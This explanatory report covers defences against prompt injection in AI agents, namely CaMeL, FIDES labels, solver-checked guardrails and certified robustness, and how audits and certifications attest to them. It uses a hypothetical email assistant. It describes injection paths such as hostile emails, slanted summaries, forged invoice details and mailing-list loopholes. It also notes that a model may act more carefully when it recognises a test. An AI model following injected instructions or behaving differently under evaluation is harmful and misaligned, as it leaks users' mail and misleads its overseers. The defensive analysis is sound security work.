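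CaMeL guarantees that retrieved data cannot change the program that the privileged model wrote, and that every tool call satisfies the policy for that tool. Retrieved data can still affect a choice that the program already contains, such as "if the email proposes a meeting, add it to the calendar". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a small formal language, explains that policies based on tags can be trusted because changing data tagged as untrusted cannot change any value that the software recognises as trusted.

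The guarantee assumes that the interpreter, tags and policies are correct and that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model reads it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as a gap in the design, along with manipulated outputs and side channels. Side channels leak information indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes.

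*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover email, travel, banking and chat, while completing a comparable share of tasks. A few successful attacks would not contradict the guarantee, because an attack that only changes the text of a summary can succeed without breaking any policy.

Two extensions from autumn 2026 address limits of the original design. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as "the assistant shall eventually tell the user about every message it refused to send". *CaMeLoT* adds a logic for stating such rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers multi-agent systems, where untrusted data from one agent could become part of the next agent's instructions. Its interpreter keeps this data separate from the instructions and preserves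 the tags when values pass between agents. The evaluation used only a trivial policy, so it did not test how well realistic policies stop leaks.

### Information-flow control

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system from Microsoft called FIDES and define more precisely what checks on labels can guarantee. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, the set of people who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

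{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a tool call with real consequences only if the call and all its inputs are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends data to the recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

The confidentiality policy alone limits who can receive which information, but it does not stop an injected instruction from triggering a message. The integrity policy alone would let the user forward one of Priya's emails to the accountant, who was not one of its original readers, as long as the system treats the content as trusted. This would break the confidentiality policy, but presumably the user wants it. Enforcing both policies gives stronger protection but blocks this ordinary request.

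Once a simple agent with these labels has read one stranger's email, everything the model outputs is untrusted, so the agent can send nothing for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. A more permissive policy can also allow untrusted text in a message, as long as the decision to send it and the recipient are trusted.

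Sometimes the plan has to depend on what an email says. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, a quarantined model can read the mail and return only yes or no. An attacker who controls this answer can influence the plan by one bit, which the policy may allow. But to fill in the entry, the quarantined model also has to extract the date and participants, which an email could manipulate.

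The confidentiality property that FIDES can enforce is called explicit secrecy. Take a particular sequence of steps, and let *g* be its combined effect on the stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires

*g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means that the public parts are equal. With the sequence of steps held fixed, secrets cannot affect anything that an outsider sees.

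Secrets can still affect which sequence takes place. If the assistant writes to the accountant only when a confidential email mentions a lawsuit, receiving a message reveals the lawsuit, even if the message contains only a greeting. A stronger property, noninterference, rules this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because the agent could do almost nothing publicly visible after reading a secret. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network packets. Its guarantee depends on correct labels and on trustworthy user messages, system prompts and tool descriptions.

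Using OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, because the planning model could still open an untrusted variable and continue working. With the checks on, they counted none.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They labelled every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, whereas a supplier has to label data without knowing where attacks will appear. They also excluded some results that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including attacks that changed text, such as by slanting a summary, without altering the agent's plan or breaking confidentiality. The test used a single static attack, but that matters less here than it would for a detector, because the protection comes from rules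 in the code and the test mainly checks that the code works.

The protection also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| GPT-4o agent | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
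| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent under the same checks but much worse than an agent without them. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss, raising the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

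Better models cannot recover all of the lost utility. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES deliberately blocks these because the file is untrusted. A user who tells the email assistant to do whatever Priya's message asks would face the same problem. The assistant could list the actions Priya requests and let the user choose, but the user would then do part of the work.

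### "Provably secure" relative to what?

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires an agent to state each action in a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into logic. A solver then checks whether the current state, the action and a set of safety rules are consistent, and the system blocks the action if they are not.

One example is an agent that makes payments under two rules. Total payments may not exceed the daily limit, and only a user with high privileges may change that limit from 500. If the agent has already paid 350 and requests another 300, the total would be 650. That contradicts the first rule, so the payment does not go through. The paper's introduction invokes Gödel and Turing, but the proof uses neither of their theorems.

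The proof shows that if the starting state satisfies the rules and every action goes through the check, every later state satisfies them too. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has checked. The argument is sound if the translation into logic captures everything the action does, and Wu and colleagues assume that it does. The formula also has to fix every relevant value. A solver checks only whether some values satisfy the rules, so if the formula left the payment amount unspecified, the solver could choose a small amount and approve a large payment.

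Wu and colleagues tested the payment agent on 60 attacks and 30 legitimate requests that they generated themselves. With five models, no attack succeeded and no legitimate request failed, while a sixth model produced no valid runs. The researchers describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism rather than a statistical measure of security. One of the defences they used for comparison failed to stop split payments because it checked each payment separately, which a running total would have fixed.

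The payment rules would not prevent a prompt injection that stays within the limit. They do not restrict who receives the money or who requests the payment, so an agent could follow a stranger's email, pay the stranger 400 and still satisfy every rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this general limitation. Their verifier proves that no action breaks the written rules, "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors", so "Provably compliant with its rules" would have been a more accurate title for their paper.

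*PACE* (October 2026) is more careful, stating that its certificates do not establish noninterference. Its guarantees assume that permissions come only from authenticated requests, that the description of each action covers its actual effects, and that the software applies every required check. An assessor could check each of these assumptions for a particular product.

### Certified robustness of the model itself

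All these systems leave the model easy to fool. Another line of research, certified robustness, tries to prove something about the model's own responses. For an input *x* and a set *N*(*x*) of slightly altered versions, a certificate guarantees that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*)

where *f* might be a guard's verdict or the model's decision to call a tool.

Voting is a simple way to obtain such a guarantee. Suppose a guard distributes the words of an email among 25 groups according to their position, classifies each group separately and takes the majority verdict. If it classifies 18 groups as "harmless" and 7 as "attack", replacing any five words can change at most five of those classifications. That would still leave a majority of at least 13 to 12 for "harmless", so the guarantee covers every replacement of up to five words, including untested ones.

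This is a real proof, but it provides little assurance against prompt injection. The stranger writes the whole email and has no reason to stay within five words of a text the supplier has certified. Inserting a word at the beginning would also move every later word into a different group. To tolerate more replacements, the guard would generally need more groups, so each verdict would be based on fewer words. The certificate also does not establish that the verdict is correct. If the guard classifies an attack as harmless, the certificate guarantees only that it will classify similar emails the same way.

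### Addresses and slanted summaries

Proofs about the software work well for the address rule because "the recipient is in *U*" is a precise condition that a program can check. A rule such as "the summary is not slanted by an email's author" has no comparable condition, because deciding whether a summary is slanted requires judging what the email says, what is true and what matters to the user.

Labels do not help, because any summary of an email has to depend on what its author wrote. A policy that refuses all text derived from untrusted mail would block every summary of a stranger's message, while a policy that accepts such text would let slanted summaries through. Costa and colleagues mention that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted inputs where this matters, but that would prevent the assistant from sending any summary of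 untrusted mail.

An injection that makes a summary hide a supplier's price increase could cost the user a lot of money without sending private data anywhere unauthorised or triggering anything outside the agent's permissions. This is a counterexample to a claim in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a programming language that tracks what an agent's code may do. The paper claims that any injection that causes real harm must do at least one of those two things.

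The supplier can still enforce a narrower property by having the quarantined model summarise each email in a separate call. A stranger's email can then distort its own summary but not the summary of Priya's email. Ordinary software can print the sender's address above each summary, so the user would know whose account they were reading. However, the user could no longer get one summary of a whole discussion.

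### What can still go wrong

The written policy may not match what the buyer wants. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example in which the policy for sending mail requires a trusted subject and body, but the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. That may suit some tasks, but it would break the email assistant's address rule. Replies are also a problem, because if asking for one counts as supplying the sender's address, a stranger can get their address into *U* by writing an email that the user wants to answer. A fooled model could then put private information in the reply.

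An attack can also succeed by corrupting a value, even when the assistant carries out every step of the plan as intended. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the accountant the bank details from a supplier's invoice, and the invoice is forged. The assistant reads the right email and writes to the right person, but the account number it sends belongs to the attacker. The accountant may then pay the wrong account even though the address rule holds.

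Suppliers often let the user override a refusal. The property then becomes "no mail goes to an address that the user neither supplied nor approved", which offers little protection once the user approves requests out of habit. The labels in FIDES can reduce the number of requests, because the assistant needs to ask only when a policy would block a call. Amer and colleagues add that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to refuse. They cite experiments in which people overrelied on AI less when the interface was designed to make them think, though such designs also made the experience somewhat worse for users.

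Faults in the software can also break the property. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* treats the cloud-hosted model as a possible attacker, but its design relies on several trusted components: a compiler, a library, the software that runs the code and, optionally, a local model that handles classified data. Reviewers can use a short list like this to decide where to look for faults.

Testers can check these components without first fooling a model. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a program issues chosen requests directly, so the results measure the software's checks and not the model's behaviour. The email assistant's testers could likewise send the monitor thousands of forbidden calls, with addresses in unusual formats, multiple recipients and blind-copied recipients. Blocking them all would not prove that the monitor is correct, but a failure would point to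 a fault in ordinary code that a programmer could probably find and fix.

Even a correct proof about correct code may not guarantee security in practice, as Spectre showed for the seL4 kernel. The theorem still held for the mathematical model of the hardware, but that model left out the timing differences through which real processors could leak secrets.

Designs like CaMeL and FIDES depend on similar descriptions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes borrowing techniques from cryptographic software so that the interpreter's running time does not depend on secrets. For the email assistant, an unnoticed assumption about mail delivery may be more dangerous than one about processors. The monitor checks the address in the call, but that address may belong to a mailing list that a stranger has joined, or to a colleague whose mail forwards automatically to an outside account. A supplier that promises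 to enforce the address rule has to state whether the rule covers those cases.

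## What auditors, certificates and assurance cases can attest

The supplier of the email assistant may now have a guard, a measured attack success rate, a red team's report and a monitor that enforces the address rule. Few buyers could check all of these themselves, so most rely on an auditor's report or a certificate. How much they learn about prompt injection depends on what the auditor has confirmed.

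### Four things an auditor can attest

An auditor can attest that a control exists, that it operated over a stated period, that a team tested the system competently, or that the system resists a stated attacker.

| What the auditor attests | Evidence for the email assistant | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A guard exists | Code and configuration that send every incoming email to the guard | The guard was off for most of the year |
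| The guard operated from January to June | Logs from the mail server and the guard, and records of outages | The guard ran on every email and missed most attacks |
| A team tested the assistant competently | The test plan, the raw results and the planted weaknesses that the team found | The team found serious weaknesses and the supplier left them in place |
| The assistant resists a stated attacker | The auditor's own attacks, up to that attacker's budget, and a review of the code that limits the damage | An attacker with more money or a better idea succeeds |

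Auditors often work from samples, but sampling is poorly suited to some controls. Suppose the assistant handled 400,000 emails between January and June, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds all of them in the guard's log. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 5 per cent of the emails, or 20,000, could still have skipped the guard. A program that compares the two logs for all 400,000 emails would show whether any did, and would take little more work.

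Reviewing a test is also different from repeating it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessor might find that the supplier's 3,000 attack emails were variations on 30 templates, but even a flawless review of those emails would not reveal an attack that nobody had thought to include.

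Most certificates do not claim that a system resists attackers. One reason is that few standards specify an attacker. Another is that an attacker with a new kind of malicious email can refute the claim the day after the auditor signs it. It is safer to certify that a guard against prompt injection ran from January to June, because later attacks cannot make that false.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. An auditor can confirm that such records exist without judging how well the product withstood the attacks.

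### A HITRUST assessment, level by level

HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certification is common in health care, requires security assessments of AI systems, such as red teaming or penetration testing. Organisations must carry these out before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year. They must also take the countermeasures "deemed necessary based on the results".

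The assessor examines these duties at five levels: policy, procedure, implemented, measured and managed. For the email assistant, the assessor would look for a policy that commits the supplier to the tests and a procedure for how staff carry them out. The scoring rules also allow for undocumented policies and procedures.

At the "implemented" level, the assessor picks a sample of the supplier's security reports, compares their dates with the yearly cycle and the release dates of new models, and checks that the supplier made the necessary repairs. The "measured" level concerns figures such as how often the supplier tests and how well its countermeasures work. At the "managed" level, the assessor looks for a process for treating risks and checks how often the supplier applied it to the problems it found.

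A supplier that does well at all five levels has shown that it tests regularly and acts on the results, but the requirement sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. Its example threats are poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's responses. HITRUST lists OWASP's entry on prompt injection among the documents that discuss such testing. However, an assessor who followed only the requirement's wording could accept a year of reports on tests that never included prompt injection, such as a hostile email sent to the assistant.

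HITRUST classifies the requirement's function as detection and decision support, and makes no claim that it prevents attacks.

### Certifying an organisation or an agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern AI. *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a service page from the certifier ERM CVS, describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the organisation's risk methodology, governance and accountability, then test how that governance operates in practice, including whether it fits the AI systems in use. Surveillance audits follow, with recertification after three years.

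AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as focusing on organisational practices, whereas laws such as the EU AI Act target individual systems. The email assistant's supplier might therefore deserve its certificate even if the assistant leaked mail in one attempt out of ten, as long as the right people had assessed, recorded and accepted the risk by the proper procedure.

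AIUC-1, by contrast, applies to particular agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC described the certification process in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors assess the agent's controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification.

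Several requirements in the July 2026 release of AIUC-1 are relevant to the email assistant. B001 requires adversarial testing, including for prompt injection, at least once a quarter, and an owner and a deadline for repairs. D004 requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls, such as sending mail the user did not request.

B005 requires real-time filtering of inputs, and AIUC divides the details into things a supplier should do and things it may do. The supplier should put automated moderation tools in front of the model and set confidence thresholds for them. Periodically evaluating the filter's false positives and false negatives is optional, so an assistant could satisfy B005 with a filter whose miss rate nobody had measured. Under D003, the supplier should limit how often an agent may use its tools, but human approval of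 sensitive tool calls is optional.

The quarterly attacks partly compensate for this, because a useless guard would probably show up in the results. They bring AIUC-1 much closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to a claim about attackers. But neither B001 nor D004 states how many attacks may succeed before an agent fails. A buyer needs the test report as well as the certificate, to check the attack success rate, the number of tries and the configuration. AIUC writes that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety.

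### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The email assistant's supplier could submit a version that only reads mail and then sell one that also sends it. Zeltser also notes that the vendor chooses its auditor and that audit firms compete for repeat business.

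The larger conflict of interest is at AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

AIUC also helps its clients prepare for the final audit. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how AIUC's staff look for gaps in a client's controls, work with the client to close them and then test the agent. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, so this is a sympathetic account.

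ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets the rules for certifying against ISO/IEC 42001, is stricter on this point. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, quotes a clause that forbids certifiers from consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management systems for the clients they certify. This removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because the clients still pay the certifiers.

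AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a reasonable argument, but only for losses that the policy covers and somebody notices, and nobody files a claim when a stranger reads a user's mail undetected. An insurer can also protect itself by raising premiums or capping payouts, which doesn't make the assistant safer. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

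### What Illinois will require auditors to check

Illinois's AI safety act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers (a legal category for major companies that build the most advanced models) to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

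McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor.

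According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their models. The auditor also assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their risk processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. In effect, the auditor attests that controls exist and operate.

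These audits probably cover prompt injection only indirectly. The email assistant's supplier is unlikely to be a large frontier developer, and a leaked medical letter is not a catastrophe as the law defines it. But the company that built the underlying model might have promised in its framework to test whether injected instructions could make its agents take part in a major cyberattack. The auditor would then have to check that the company ran those tests, and could report full compliance even if some of the attacks succeeded.

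### How long the evidence lasts

Test results apply only to the configuration tested, and they lose value as attackers invent new techniques, even if the product doesn't change. Beard reports that his firm, LRQA, sees yearly validation coming under pressure for these reasons.

AIUC calls a change material if it could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier assurance conclusion. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the organisation can demonstrate that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is feasible for ordinary code. For a language model, the only way to find out whether an update affected its responses to old attacks is to run them again. For the email assistant, the contract could define the triggers like this:

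| Trigger | What testers repeat | What usually stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new sampling settings | All attack tests and the test for wrongful refusals | The review of the monitor's code |
| A new system prompt or guard | All attack tests on the complete assistant | The review of the monitor's code |
| A new tool or permission | The threat model, the check that the monitor covers every action, and attacks that could use the tool | The review of unchanged code |
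| A change to the monitor | The code review and direct tests with forbidden calls | Measurements of how often the model requests such calls |
| A published attack, an incident or a near miss | That attack and variations on it | Everything else, unless the attack works |
| Users with more sensitive mail | The decision about acceptable risk | The measured rates |
| Three months without any other trigger | A new search by attackers with current tools | The code reviews |

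The supplier can act on the first trigger only if it knows the model has changed. Its contract with the model's provider should therefore require notice of updates, which AIUC lists as evidence a reviewer might examine.

A single numerical trigger for formal approval could miss important changes. AIUC-1 gives a 10 per cent change in evaluation performance, in either direction, as an example of a change that needs such approval. An update might keep the assistant's score on ordinary tasks within that range while raising its leak rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so the supplier needs a separate trigger for leaks.

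In its June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof, NIST recommends continuous monitoring and updates instead of a "one and done" approach to security. Red teams keep searching for attacks, developers update the guardrails against the attacks they find, and operators limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. Vassilev compares such exploits to unknown flaws in conventional software, which have often taken the resources of a nation state to find and use.

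A rough calculation explains how the parts of this model fit together. Let *C* be the cost of finding an email that works, *n* the number of copies the attacker can send before the supplier blocks it, *s* the share that succeed and *g* the attacker's gain from each success. The attack is profitable if

*n* × *s* × *g* > *C*

An attacker who spends $20,000 (*C*) and sends 10,000 copies of an email (*n*), with a 5 per cent success rate and a gain of $50 per leak (*g*), takes in $25,000 and makes a profit of $5,000. If the supplier notices and blocks the email after 1,000 copies, the attacker takes in $2,500 and loses $17,500. Repairing the weaknesses that red teams find raises *C*, fast updates reduce *n*, and limiting what one leak can expose reduces *g*.

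The calculation works only for attackers who want money. An intelligence service that wants one minister's mail may pay $20,000 for a single success, so against that attacker the supplier has to rely mainly on limiting the damage. *C* can also fall as better attacking models come out, even if the assistant hasn't changed, so the supplier has to keep re-estimating it.

### Do few incidents show that a system is secure?

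A supplier without test results may instead report that no customer has ever complained of a leak. Such a record can mean little, as the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications illustrates. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, OWASP based the ranking three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on the number of incidents alone.

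Respan reports that the project's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations work so hard to stop prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. Invicti, another security vendor, gives the same explanation and adds that the count reflects defensive spending rather than a shrinking risk. SC Media (2026) reports that practitioners rank prompt injection highly because of the effort that goes into mitigating it.

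The count does not establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed, how many victims notice, how many of those victims publicly disclose the incident and how the database classifies it. If attackers make 100,000 attempts on one product and 1 per cent succeed, there are 1,000 leaks. If victims notice one in ten and publicly disclose one in 20 of those, the database gains five records. It would also gain five records from a second product that is far easier to attack, if attackers made only five attempts, all of them succeeded and every victim publicly disclosed the leak.

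How incidents are classified may also matter. If an injected instruction makes an assistant send out private mail, the incident could be recorded under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, which are separate categories on OWASP's list, instead of prompt injection.

The defence effect also has the weakness Herley found in other security claims. If people take few incidents as evidence that defenders are working hard, and many as evidence that the danger is great, no incident count could lower the ranking. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing similar products with strong and weak defences. If it is right, the weakly defended products should have more incidents for the same number of attempts.

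For the email assistant, a clean record would become useful if the supplier also reported how many attack emails had reached its users and how it would have noticed a leak. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the attacks failed, went unnoticed or never happened.

### An assurance case for the email assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and states the doubts that remain. AIUC recommends something similar for high-risk uses of AI in finance, a documented conclusion that identifies the system and its permitted uses, the evidence, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new review. A short case for the email assistant, with invented results, could begin with this claim:

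> Until 31 December 2026, version 4.2 of the assistant, in the listed configuration, will send private mail to a stranger in at most one in 1,000 attempts by an attacker who controls one incoming email and has no copy of the product to practise on.

The argument divides outgoing messages by recipient. The monitor blocks messages to addresses that the user did not supply. It allows any reply the user asks the model to send to the stranger, so for these replies the claim depends on how rarely the model includes private information.

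The supplier has three pieces of evidence for the monitor. An outside reviewer found four functions through which the assistant can send data out and confirmed that each calls the monitor. A test program sent 10,000 forbidden calls directly to the monitor, which blocked them all. The logs for July to September record a monitor decision for each of the 212,000 outgoing messages.

The evidence about replies comes from attacks. An outside red team found one email that made the assistant quote the subject line of another message in its reply. The supplier then changed the system prompt, so all earlier measurements were out of date. Testers wrote 3,000 new emails, each based on a different idea, and had a simulated user request a reply to each. No private information appeared in any reply, so the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the leak rate for emails of this kind is 0.1 per cent.

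The supplier then lists its unresolved doubts:

- Real attackers may write emails unlike the 3,000 in the test.
- The model may have recognised the simulated inboxes and behaved more carefully in them.
- The success check searched for planted names and numbers, so it could have missed private information that the model had reworded.
- An address that the user supplied may belong to a mailing list with strangers on it.
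- Anyone can buy a subscription, so a real attacker may well have a copy to practise on.

The last doubt is the most serious because it limits the claim's relevance, even though it doesn't weaken the evidence for the claim. The supplier may have shown that the assistant resists a kind of attacker who is very rare. The supplier could restrict sales to verified companies, or replace the claim with one about an attacker who owns a subscription and retest the assistant with that attacker's advantages.

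If the buyer accepts the claim anyway, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. Suppose the buyer has 500 employees who each ask for a reply to an attack email once a month, which makes 6,000 attempts a year. At the claimed limit, the buyer should expect about six leaks a year, or $60,000 in losses if each costs $10,000. The claim doesn't cover slanted summaries, so the buyer might accept them provided that staff open the original email before paying an invoice. The buyer's head of security would sign for both risks until 31 December. As AIUC also insists, the organisation using the system has to make this decision rather than the assessor.

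### Trying to defeat the case

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. The supplier collects evidence for a claim it has already chosen, so its staff have little reason to look for anything that would undermine it. All the evidence can be true and still leave out the problem. For example, the reviewer found four functions that send data out, but the assistant may also send automatic read receipts, which nobody on the team thinks of as mail. A well-organized argument can also make readers more confident than a set of test reports would, because they check the steps they are shown and don't look for missing ones.

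The usual reply is to have independent reviewers try to defeat the assurance case rather than grade the document. They would try to produce a leak, find a path that the argument omits, or describe a realistic situation in which all the evidence is true but the claim is false. AIUC's proposal has a similar step, in which people separate from development challenge the test plan, thresholds and limitations. The supplier should give the reviewers the code, the logs and enough time, and publish any objections it rejects, with its reasons.

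An auditor who hopes for more work from the supplier has a reason to be lenient. A bonus for each flaw found would correct this, but Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, and a rule like that would exclude the bonus. A supplier could instead pay the auditor a fixed fee and offer outsiders a separate bounty for finding flaws.

Independent reviewers reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. They may share the supplier's assumptions, particularly if they trained in the same field, and so miss flaws in its assurance case. But they can challenge a specific step in a written argument, such as the assumption that a stranger has no subscription. They can't do this with a certificate that gives only a product name and a date.
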